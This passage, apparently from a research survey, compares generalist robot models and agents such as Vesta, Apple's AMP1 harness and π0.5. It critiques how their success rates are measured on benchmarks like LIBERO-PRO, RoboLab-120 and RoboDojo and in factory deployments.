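The best absolute figure comes from Mercedes-Benz factories, where Apollo 2 robots had a 96% success rate. UA.News says the robots assembled car components, but kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes an easier job, in which they took parts from shared containers and laid them out in trays in the order the assembly line needed. That is still useful work, and a result from a real factory is more informative than a laboratory demonstration, but it covers only one repetitive job. Parada, who helps build one of the broadest robot models, told reporters that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to perform a broad range of tasks.

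According to Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 2*, each model "has a specialist role", but they operate as one system. In effect, ER 2 is a general planner in charge of a set of services. It can direct the VLA, a web search or a Boston Dynamics robot dog through the same kind of call, and it can stop the robot when someone comes too close. The VLA itself handles a very broad range of tasks, however, so the system is far from having a separate controller for each one.

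### One planner in place of four

Researchers often build separate reasoning models for robots to handle navigation, object location and planning. In *Vesta*, Bjorck, Li and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained a single model to do all three, starting from an open VLM with eight billion parameters. It keeps a record of earlier images and completed steps, and outputs the next step in words for another model to carry out.

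Bjorck and colleagues compared Vesta with the best rival in each category, which is roughly the comparison between a generalist and a bank of specialists:

| Ability | Vesta | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Locating objects | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| Reasoning about scenes | 68.7 | 64.8 |
| Navigation | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| Planning the next step | 75.4 | 38.5 |
| Average | 67.4 | 57.0 |

Planning accounts for roughly nine tenths of Vesta's lead of about ten points. Bjorck and colleagues designed the planning benchmark themselves. Given a recording of a task, the model repeatedly chooses the next step from a list. They excluded the test tasks from training, but Vesta had been trained to plan with this kind of memory, which probably gave it an advantage. Vesta tied with its best rival on navigation, the only category where that rival was a narrow specialist.

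A tie with the navigation specialist still has some value, because the specialist could only navigate. When asked about anything else, it always answered with two right turns.

The better evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Bjorck and colleagues trained three models from the same starting weights with the same total training budget, one on navigation data, one on reasoning data and one on the full mix. The mixed model scored 1.4 points higher than the navigation model on navigation and 3.9 points higher than the reasoning model on reasoning. The navigation gain could easily be chance, even with 1,839 test episodes, but the mixed model did no worse on either task despite dividing its budget among several abilities. For planning and perception, sharing weights seems to be harmless or slightly helpful.

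Vesta replaces several planners with one, but it still relies on separate lower-level systems to move the robot. In tests on a two-armed robot, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 carried out the steps. The tasks, such as opening drawers one by one to find an object without opening any drawer twice, required memory. Adding Vesta raised the average success rate by 38.3 percentage points over GR00T alone, and by 25 over the same set-up with the untrained VLM as planner. Most of the remaining failures came from GR00T's movements or its misinterpretation of instructions. In a simulated humanoid, Vesta instead passed waypoints to a controller based on SONIC.

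### How Apple's agent controls an arm

In a paper from Apple, Bagherieh and colleagues used no learned robot policy. They built AMP1, a harness (the software that connects a general model to its tools), and ran it with 13 models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, without demonstrations or further training.

In each turn, the model writes Python code, runs it, and reads the output and any images the code displays. The code can request camera pictures, depth measurements and the arm's position. The harness also groups the depth points into separate objects and tracks them. It sometimes merges two objects that touch, but the model can correct this.

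To move the arm, the model lists waypoints. Each has a position and orientation for the gripper, an arrival time, and a command to open or close. The harness fills in the path between them. If the gripper should be at position p₀ at time t₀ and at p₁ at time t₁, its position in between is

p(t) = p₀ + σ(u)(p₁ − p₀), with u = (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀) and σ(u) = 10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵

The curve σ makes the arm start and stop gently. For a movement of 30 centimetres in two seconds, the gripper has covered about 3 centimetres after half a second and 15 after one second. The harness then computes the joint angles for every point on the path using a standard calculation called inverse kinematics. It rejects a path that the arm cannot reach or that would require too much speed, and reports the reason. It can check for collisions if the model requests it. The basic version has no function for choosing a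 grasp or a place to put something down.

One simulated episode, in which the arm puts a banana in a bowl, took eight turns:

1. The model reads the instruction, lists the visible objects and displays two camera views.
2. It fits a box around the banana's points and reads the height of the table.
3. It plans a grasp. A curved banana's centre may lie outside the fruit, so it picks the nearest point on the banana, previews the movement and runs a collision check, which reports that the gripper would touch the table.
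4. It raises the grasp slightly and moves the arm into position.
5. It confirms from the wrist camera that the banana is between the fingers, closes them and lifts.
6. The gripper has closed further during the lift, which suggests that the banana slipped or turned. The model locates the bowl again and plans a higher path.
7. It estimates that the banana now hangs about 7 centimetres below the gripper, carries it over the rim and lowers it.
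8. It opens the gripper, and the banana drops into the bowl.

A VLA would do all this in a few action chunks, without explicit geometry. The agent is slower, but people can inspect every decision, and the model can correct a mistake it wasn't trained to handle.

### Results without practice

The main simulated test was RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tasks for a single arm, with ten episodes of each. Bagherieh and colleagues compare AMP1 with entries on the public leaderboard and with Astranomy, an agent from NVIDIA:

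| System | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon | Agent | 85.6% |
| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 | Agent | 82.8% |
| Astranomy with GPT-6 Astra | Agent | 74.8% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI with GPT-6 Astra | Agent | 57.1% |
| Lakeside | Learned policy | 51.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World-action model | 42.9% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% |

The agents from NVIDIA and SenseNova also scored higher than every learned policy, so the general finding does not depend on Apple's harness alone. Vague instructions made little difference to AMP1, which still succeeded 84.0% of the time with Argon, while FLUX 3 Action fell to 28.4% and π0.5 to 15.2%.

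The simulator gave AMP1 perfect depth and exact camera positions, whereas VLAs typically use only ordinary images. Bagherieh and colleagues tested how much this advantage mattered. With Opus 5.5, success fell from 82.8% to 81.1% without depth, and to 75.8% when the agent had only images and the arm's own readings. In that last condition, the model often worked out the wrist camera's properties by moving the arm to known positions and comparing the images. So the extra information doesn't explain the lead over learned policies, at least for a strong model. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the same restriction cut success from 51.6% to 10.7%.

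The other advantage is time. The simulation pauses while the model reasons, so nothing falls, rolls or walks past in the meantime.

Trials on real robots avoid the pause. Bagherieh and colleagues tested AMP1 with Opus 5.5 against π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action on 12 tasks with a Franka arm, nine times each. The table shows successes for six of the tasks and for all 12 together. The last column is for a version of AMP1 that could not restart the arm after an error.

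| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 | AMP1, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube and banana into a bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Canned food into a bin | 2 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| All tools except the hammer into a bin | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Upside-down bowl onto a plate | 2 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Four cubes into a row with a spatula | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Cover cubes with cups, uncover the yellow one | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
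| All 12 tasks (108 trials) | 30 | 49 | 104 | 94 |

The arm stops by itself when it hits something too hard. AMP1 could clear the error and carry on, but such a stop ended the trial for π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action. Apple's headline claim, that AMP1 fails 20 times less often than π0.5 and 15 times less often than FLUX, depends on this difference. Without recovery, AMP1 failed 14 times instead of four, which reduces the ratios to about six and four, and it did worse than FLUX on the canned food. It is sensible for an agent to restart after a bump, but a few lines of ordinary software might have let the other two models do the same, and a fair test would have tried that.

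Even so, 94 against 49 is a large gap. But the tasks, which Apple chose, also favour a model that is good at reasoning. Many depend on exclusions, sorting by size or remembering what is under a cup. None involves folding cloth or plugging in a cable, the kinds of task on which robot policies trained on demonstrations do best. Gemini Robotics-ER, which also controlled robots through code, could not fold a dress without examples.

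Some of AMP1's solutions were inventive. In one episode, the upside-down bowl was too wide to grip, so the agent slid the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. In another, a mustard bottle stood 4 centimetres out of reach, and the agent tipped it over with a wooden spoon. Such solutions are rare, and most of the agent's success seems to come from careful, routine geometry. In 1,200 simulated episodes with Opus 5.5, the model measured a container before putting something in it in 66% of cases and pushed an object it could not grasp in 4%.

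### The cost in time

Successful real-world trials with AMP1 took 280 seconds on average. The arm was executing commands for only 69 of those seconds, and reasoning, including the time to run code and process images, took the other 211. FLUX 3 Action averaged 44 seconds and π0.5 averaged 62, but only on the tasks they could do, which were mostly the easier ones. Times on the cube and banana are more comparable because all three models succeeded every time. There, AMP1 took 182 seconds, FLUX 30 and π0.5 26.

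AMP1 is therefore a poor choice for a job that FLUX does reliably, even before counting the cost of calls to a frontier model. AMP1 does better on the jobs that FLUX never completes.

Bagherieh and colleagues admit that the agent is not yet practical, but argue that a policy that fails half its tasks is not practical either. They expect the delay to shrink, partly because the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly tenfold a year. But a lower price does not necessarily mean a faster answer, and the robot has to wait for the answer. Less reasoning would shorten the delay but make the agent less reliable, since the higher reasoning setting raised Opus 5.5's success on RoboLab-120 by 14.6 points. Argon gained only 2.3 points from it, so the trade-off may be smaller for better models.

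Even with faster replies, the model could not change a movement while the arm is carrying it out, so it might fail to notice an object slipping partway through.

### Learning from practice without changing the weights

AMP1 had strong zero-shot results on RoboLab-120 but did much worse on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated two-arm tasks in which it received ordinary images without depth or camera calibration. Without practice, it succeeded 26.4% of the time with Opus 5.5, compared with 68.9% for Q0-Preview, the best entry on the leaderboard.

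Bagherieh and colleagues then gave the agent a folder for saving notes and code. It practised each task in rounds of four attempts, up to 48 in total, and learned only whether each attempt succeeded. After each round, one copy of the agent compared the attempts and rewrote the folder. In a task based on Mahjong, for example, the robot had to stand a tile upright in a row. The agent compared a failed attempt with a successful one, saw that the tile's symbol was upside down in the failure, and recorded which end was the top. Its success rate on new layouts of that task rose from 10% to 100%.

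Across all 42 tasks, practice raised the success rate to 84.1%, a very good result for a method that needs no demonstrations and no training of the network. The limit of 48 attempts applied to each run of practice, though. The team did five runs for each task, which allows up to 240 attempts, and kept the folder that did best on a separate set of layouts. A single run would presumably have a somewhat lower average success rate.

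The folders also work for other models. Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% after its own practice and 42.7% with the folders written by Opus 5.5.

In a second experiment, the agent attempted each task just once, in random order, and kept only lessons that might help with any task. Its success rate over the whole set rose to 57.6%. After the first 10 tasks, its success rate on the last 12, which it had not yet tried, had risen from 24% to 47%. This shows transfer between tasks, and unlike the transfer in earlier sections, it leaves a readable record. Much of what transferred was knowledge about the robot, such as its coordinate system and physical limits, along with general code for grasping and placing.

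Practice also saves time. In the repeated-practice experiment, later episodes reused saved code, which halved the number of calls to the model. If reasoning time also halved in the real trials, a success would still take almost three minutes on average.

### What the harness contributes

Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than any change to the harness. Their own experiments on RoboLab-120 mostly support this. Success rates ranged from 12.8% with the weakest model to 85.6% with Argon, and within the Claude Opus family they rose from 35.2% with Opus 4.5 to 82.8% with Opus 5.5.

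But the comparison with Astranomy suggests that the tools matter too. On the same 30 tasks with the same model, Opus 5.5, Astranomy succeeded 25.3% of the time and AMP1 84.7%. Astranomy asks the model for one small movement at a time, does not let it run code, and has no editable model of the scene. A general model with poor tools can evidently do worse than a VLA, so it is more accurate to say that the model matters most once the tools are good.

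In another experiment, the team added routines that choose a grasp, plan a collision-free path and pick up the object. These raised success by up to 17.6 points for the six weakest models but lowered it by up to 7.5 points for the four strongest. Bagherieh and colleagues explain that a packaged routine retries a failed grasp internally and reports only that the pick failed, whereas a model that commands each movement can see the object slip and change its approach.

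This is some evidence against the idea that the best system will be a general planner on top of many specialised skills, since the skills became a hindrance as the planner improved. It isn't decisive, because the routines were imperfect and a better one might help even Argon. HarnessPAI, an agent that uses a fine-tuned VLA for movement and refines its program over trial runs, scored 96.5% on LIBERO-PRO, slightly above the 95.2% that AMP1 scored without any practice.

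### Which model is the specialist?

Bagherieh and colleagues present these results as generalist models outperforming specialists, using "specialists" to mean VLAs and world-action models. Earlier sections called π0.5 the generalist and a policy trained only to fold boxes the specialist. Both uses are defensible, because π0.5 can do many jobs with many objects, but they are all robot jobs, while Claude can also explain a contract or fix a program.

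The change of terms matters because the real-robot trials did not test whether a general model beats a policy built for the job, since neither baseline was built for one of the 12 tasks. The simulated results come closer to testing this, because they compare AMP1 with programs that human experts wrote and debugged for the tasks. On seven tasks from a benchmark called robosuite, AMP1 succeeded in all 700 episodes, while the experts' programs succeeded 82.6% of the time. On two household tasks with a mobile robot, AMP1 succeeded 96% of the time, against 54% for the experts' programs. Those programs are specialists, but a policy trained for weeks to fold boxes would be much harder to beat.

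### One model, or a client with many services

AMP1 is unusually independent of specialist policies. Unlike Gato and π0.7, it did not learn from any, and it does not call any while it runs. Google and Anthropic may, however, have included some robot data in training their models. AMP1 also keeps the abilities that many VLAs lose, because its weights are unchanged.

The general model relies on other software for inverse kinematics and object tracking and, on the real robot, on a separate network that estimates depth. In Drexler's terms, these are services that the model uses. Developers can test each one separately and replace it without changing the others.

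Both descriptions therefore fit, but at different levels. Nothing in the harness is specific to lemons, hammers or bowls, so it no longer has a service for each task. It has a small set of services for functions that nearly every task needs. Drexler expected services to be specialised by task, and the result counts against that. He also expected systems to call on separate, reusable components instead of doing everything in one network, and here that approach worked better than a VLA that turns images directly into movement.

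Practice reintroduces some specialisation. The 84.1% result on RoboDojo required a separate folder of notes for each task, much like keeping a fine-tuned copy of a network for each one. A single shared folder reached 57.6%, but with only one attempt at each task, so the gap does not show that separate folders are better. Folders of notes are also far easier to store, read and combine than copies of a network.

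The need for speed may lead developers back toward Gato's approach. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest using recordings of the agent at work to train smaller, faster policies. A compact network would then control the arm again, having learned from another AI system as Gato did, although a single general model could teach every task.

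## How generalist policies fare in independent tests

Apple chose the 12 real-robot tasks on which its agent beat π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action. Most success rates in the earlier sections also come from a company or laboratory that tested its own model on its own tasks. In an independent test, people who did not build the policies run all of them on the same tasks. Policies usually do much worse in these tests, but the tests have faults too, and some of their results went out of date within months.

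### Why developers' success rates are hard to compare

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a non-peer-reviewed survey of 582 papers, found that in most real-robot studies, researchers design their own tasks around the abilities they want to show. The robots, objects and definitions of success also differ between studies. If one paper reports 80% success and another 60%, the first policy may have had easier tasks.

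Someone also has to put the objects back after every attempt. That person may, without noticing, place a cup a few centimetres closer to where it was in the demonstrations, which makes the next attempt easier. Toyota's blind trials guarded against this by matching each scene to a reference image.

Partial credit can also confuse readers, who will overestimate a robot if they mistake its score for a success rate. In one test with real robots, π0.5 scored 28 out of 100 for filling a pen holder but never finished the job in ten attempts. Partial credit is still useful because it distinguishes a policy that places most of the pens from one that never touches them.

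Many studies run only 10 to 20 trials per task, and only 16.7% of the surveyed papers report confidence intervals or something similar. Apple's agent succeeded in nine of nine trials on ten of its 12 tasks, which sounds conclusive. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the success rate p at which nine straight successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.66

A policy that fails a third of the time could therefore get a perfect record with some luck. Pooling all 108 trials gives a much narrower interval, from about 91% to 99%, but it describes the average over the 12 tasks, not any single task. Comparisons between policies are even less certain. If one policy succeeds in seven of ten trials and another in four, the difference could easily be chance, since two policies that both succeed half the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

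Small error rates compound over long jobs. A robot that completes each step 99% of the time finishes a job of 20 steps with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, and one of 100 steps with probability 0.37. To finish 20 steps 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.5% per step. These figures assume that every error ends the job. Noticing and repairing half its errors helps a robot as much as making half as many, so the ability to recover matters a great deal, but tests of short tasks hardly measure it.

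### LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in several earlier sections, is the standard test for VLAs. Developers usually fine-tune a model on its demonstrations, then test it on the same tasks, with the same objects and instructions. Only the starting positions change, by amounts too small to see. According to the survey, several recent models average above 98%, which puts them within about two points of each other. With 50 attempts at each of 40 tasks, chance can shift a score by about 0.6 points either way, and the choice of checkpoint or training run can shift it further, so LIBERO can no longer show which of the leading models is best.

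*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on the same tasks with larger changes to the objects' appearance, the starting positions, the wording of the instructions, the task itself or the background. All three models had scored above 90% on the original benchmark. When the objects moved or the task changed, their success rates usually fell to zero or close to it. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 did so at about 0.4 units. The highest success rate after a change of position was 38%, which π0.5 achieved on one of the four groups of tasks.

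The models reached for a bottle that was no longer there, and carried out the usual task when the instruction was "xxx". They could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on separately, but failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

Zhou and colleagues write in their introduction that the models are severely sensitive to small paraphrases, but in their results they describe the models as apparently stable when the wording changes and the task does not. They attribute this stability to overfitting, which seems right, since a policy that ignores the instruction wouldn't be affected by a paraphrase. Performance collapses when the new wording specifies a different task.

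These results don't mean the changed tasks are especially hard. On a selection of LIBERO-PRO tasks with changed positions or instructions, Bagherieh and colleagues report success rates of 95.2% for their agent with Gemini 4 Argon, without practice, and 34.9% for π0.5. Some of the agent's failures came from unclear instructions in the benchmark, which might not specify, for example, which side of the stove counts as the front.

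The models had been fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow demonstrations, with a separate copy of OpenVLA for each group of tasks, so the collapse does not show whether broad training works either.

Papers on newer models also report LIBERO-PRO scores. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official protocol as 20 trials on each of ten tasks, or 200 episodes for each reported figure. At success rates near 50%, each figure is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. That is small compared with a fall from 90% to zero, but large enough to affect the ranking of models that differ by three points.

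### RoboLab-120

RoboLab-120 avoids the overlap between training and test. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to test policies trained only on real-robot recordings, so a policy can't succeed by memorising the simulator's scenes.

The benchmark has 120 pick-and-place tasks. The software rates their difficulty by adding the number of subtasks to a weight for the hardest skill, from 0 for recognising an object to 3 for turning one over. A task with one subtask that requires turning an object over scores 1 + 3 = 4, which counts as moderate. The software also records events that a success rate does not capture, such as a robot picking up an orange by mistake before completing its task.

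In the first results, from April 2026, π0.5 scored highest at 28.0%, while π0 scored 5.0%. π0.5 succeeded in 29.7% of simple tasks and 13.5% of complex ones. It did best on instructions that involved counting (65.7%) and much worse on those that depended on how an object can be used (10.0%). NVIDIA developed the benchmark with the University of Toronto and the University of Sydney. The company also makes the GR00T models, but GR00T N1.6 scored only 7.2%, so the benchmark does not seem to favour NVIDIA's own model.

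Apple's agent had reached 85.6% by November 2026, which may be close to the highest score the benchmark allows. Bagherieh and colleagues traced 121 of the agent's 173 failures with Argon to the benchmark. In 77 of these, the object's shape or weight prevented an ordinary grasp, and in 44 the software rejected a result that satisfied the instruction. They judged their own agent's failures, so an outside check would be useful. Still, the benchmark was hard in April and may already be of limited use for comparing the best systems.

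### RoboDojo

RoboDojo is a harder test, with 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots, all for two arms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, divided the simulated tasks into five groups:

- generalisation to changed scenes
- precision, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes
- long sequences of steps
- memory, such as picking an object that matches one that has disappeared on a conveyor belt
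- open tasks, which combine familiar skills in ways absent from the training data

The researchers trained 30 policies on about 21 hours of simulated demonstrations, with 100 demonstrations for each training task. The overall score is the average of the scores for the five task groups, so each group counts equally regardless of how many tasks it has. The table shows success rates on 3 July 2026 for three policies and for expert human operators, who controlled the simulated arms under the same time limits.

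| Group | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | π0.5 | ACT, one copy per task | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 8.4% | 8.2% | 0.6% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences | 14.9% | 14.7% | 0.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 4.6% | 0.1% | 74.3% |
| Open tasks | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 79.8% |
| Average | 8.8% | 6.9% | 0.3% | 76.0% |

Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest average of the 30 policies. StarVLA-α, a design that scored about 98% on LIBERO, averaged 3.2%. No policy succeeded in even 2% of the open tasks, which matter most for a claim of generality.

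The best generalists scored low but still clearly beat ACT, the small specialist from an earlier section. Broad pretraining did not guarantee this, though, since several pretrained models, including RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT, had lower average scores than ACT. ACT is also a weak baseline, because it was trained on only 100 demonstrations.

Half the generalisation episodes took place in familiar scenes and half in scenes with random backgrounds, lighting and objects, and up to 25 items of clutter. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's progress score fell from 22.0 in the familiar scenes to 1.6 in the random ones. The score for Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training on 3D space, fell from 21.3 to 7.0, which was still the highest in the random scenes. The demonstrations came from unvaried scenes, with only 100 auxiliary recordings to add variety, so the fall partly reflects the limited training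 data.

For the real-robot tests, Chen and colleagues kept the cameras and lighting fixed and reset each scene using a transparent image of the intended layout laid over the live picture. Three people scored every video without knowing which policy had produced it. π0.5 came first among ten policies with 23 successes in 180 trials (12.8%), while human operators succeeded every time. Eleven of π0.5's successes came from just two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles.

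These scores may underestimate what the developers could achieve, because the evaluators did the training themselves and a developer would probably have put more work into its own model. Later results support this. By November 2026, the best entry on the simulated leaderboard, Q0-Preview, had scored 68.9%. It is unclear how much of the rise came from better policies and how much from more training on similar tasks. But a rise of 60 points in about four months is strong evidence that the July scores did not reflect a lasting limit of learned policies. The simulated results don't show whether real-robot scores have risen as quickly.

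The next table compares the leading results with a useful reference for each test.

| Test | Leading result | For comparison | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Several models above 98% | | June 2026 |
| LIBERO-PRO, selected tasks | HarnessPAI, 96.5% | π0.5, 34.9% | November 2026 |
| RoboLab-120 | AMP1, 85.6% | Best learned policy, 51.0% | November 2026 |
| RoboDojo, simulated | AMP1 after practice, 84.1% | Q0-Preview, 68.9% | November 2026 |
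| RoboDojo, real robots | π0.5, 12.8% | People, 100% | July 2026 |

AMP1 is Apple's agent. Its practised version and HarnessPAI had rehearsed the tasks they were tested on, so those two scores are not zero-shot.

### Household tasks and shared tests on real robots

The BEHAVIOR 2026 benchmark tests much longer household jobs. As an earlier section described, one shared model completed 27.2% of episodes and a bank of policies completed 40.6%. If a job had 20 equally difficult steps, those rates would correspond to about 94% and 96% reliability per step. Sharing weights may therefore make each step only slightly less reliable but the whole job much less likely to be completed.

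Simulated results are useful to an operator only if they predict performance on real robots. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order on the simulated RoboLab-120 as on RoboArena, a shared test on real robots. RoboArena rates policies with Elo, the chess rating system, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, so a policy could top the ranking and still fail most of its tasks.

Such agreement also can't be assumed for other simulators. SimplerEnv matched real results well on the robots it was built to imitate, but the survey cites later work in which it failed to predict how recent generalist policies would perform. RoboChallenge is another attempt at a common real-robot test. According to the survey, adoption of such tests remains limited, so most real-world results can't be compared directly.

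### Which changes matter most

Factor-based tests vary properties of the scene, one at a time or in combination, to show which changes in a workplace will make a robot fail, which a single success rate can't show. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work of this kind, which found that policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting and background texture.

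This makes sense for a policy that turns images into movements. Dimmer light leaves the cup in the same part of the image, but moving the camera changes which movement the arm has to make for a given image. RoboDojo's random scenes don't contradict this, because they change lighting, clutter and objects together.

Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 real trials on three tasks, varying the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, but did not test lighting themselves. With three heights and three viewpoints, the full grid has 1,089 combinations, far too many to test for every task. Their method fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one, usually where the model's prediction is most uncertain or a result would be most informative.

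One version of the statistical model measures how similar two set-ups x and x′ are by

exp(−Σ_i (x_i − x_i′)² / ℓ_i²)

where x_i is the value of factor i, such as table height, and ℓ_i is a length that the model learns for that factor. Take two tables that differ by two inches. If ℓ is 4 inches, their similarity is 0.78, so a success at one height is good evidence about the other. If ℓ is 1 inch, the similarity is 0.02, and the evaluator has to test both. A short length therefore identifies a factor to which the policy is sensitive.

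With a budget of 100 trials, the method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing. The reduction is modest, but the method also maps where the policy fails, which is more useful to a buyer than an average.

### One test across games, language and robots

The benchmarks above cover only robot tasks. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiNet v1.0, which also covers software calls, the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, and questions about images and physical common sense. It is one of the few tests of the broad kind of generality that Gato had.

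In independent tests of GPT-5, π0 and Magma, a model trained on both digital and physical tasks, none was consistently general. GPT-5 did best on language and images but poorly at the game Overcooked. Magma often produced coordinates when the question called for a word. π0 scored close to zero on the language tasks, mostly repeating the fragment "increa".

π0 has no text output, so the researchers copied its vision-language weights into the original PaliGemma model, whose output layer had never been trained to work with the changed weights. π0's failure therefore shows that robot training changed the network a great deal, but not that it erased all the network's knowledge.

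The robot results have a more serious weakness because MultiNet measures how far each predicted action is from the recorded one, without running a robot. In the earlier example of a cup that demonstrators passed on the left (−1) or the right (+1), a policy that always outputs 0 and hits the cup has an average squared error of 1, while one that picks either safe route at random has an error of 2. GPT-5 had the lowest errors on robot data, but for many of the actions its prompt included the average value and the range, which makes it easy to guess a value with low error. Its results are therefore poor evidence that it could control a robot better than π0.

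MultiNet v1.0 also leaves out π0.5, which was already available, and all models from 2026, including π0.7, GEN-1, Gemini Robotics 2, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Guruprasad and colleagues concluded that the obstacles lay in the models' structure and training, and that better prompts helped only marginally. Apple's agent has since controlled robot arms well using general models without changing their weights, so that conclusion now seems too strong for frontier models with good tools. It may still hold for small robot models, and a new version of the test that includes both kinds would be valuable.

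### A company's claims beside the benchmarks

X Square Robot (2026) reported unusually detailed results when it released the weights of its robot model Wall-OSS-0.5 in May. It tested the model on 17 real-robot tasks without first fine-tuning it for them, which is the right way to find out whether a general model is useful by itself. The company highlighted scores of 100 for sorting blocks, 96 for sorting fruit and 82 for tightening a rope, a task that was not in the training data.

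These are progress scores, and the averages are much lower, at 50.0 on familiar tasks and 53.6 on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar tasks were presumably a little easier, since a model would not normally do better on tasks it hadn't trained on. After fine-tuning on 15 tasks, Wall-OSS-0.5 averaged 60.5, which the company says was 17.5 points more than π0.5.

The results are plausible, and X Square Robot released the model and training code, so other groups can check them. But the announcement gives neither trial counts nor completion rates. The July RoboDojo leaderboard doesn't include the model, so it has no independent figure to compare with the company's.

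### Evidence from paid work

Paid work may be the best test, because a customer can't choose easy tasks or ignore failures. The clearest figure from such work is still the 96% success rate reported for Apollo 2 robots at Mercedes-Benz. That is far above RoboDojo's scores for real robots, but the developers could prepare for that one job and setting.

The success rate also leaves out how much help the robots needed. Suppose a robot handles 120 parts an hour and a person takes one minute to deal with each failure. At 96%, the robot fails about five times an hour, and one person could look after 12 robots. At 99%, the same person could look after 50. At 50%, each robot would need a full-time helper, so it might save no labor. These estimates assume that each failure costs little, and a single damaged part could change them entirely. A useful deployment report would therefore give interventions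 per hour, the time each one took and the cost of damage, alongside the success rate.

Much existing automation has little to gain from a general policy. A welding arm that repeats one movement on identical parts does not need to recognise new objects or follow instructions. Walking robots with controllers trained only for movement are already widely used in industry. General policies are more likely to be useful in jobs like the one at Mercedes-Benz, where the position of parts varies and engineers would otherwise have to program each variation. Even there, the buyer may end up with a specialised policy, since the company Generalist adapts its base model to each customer's workflow.
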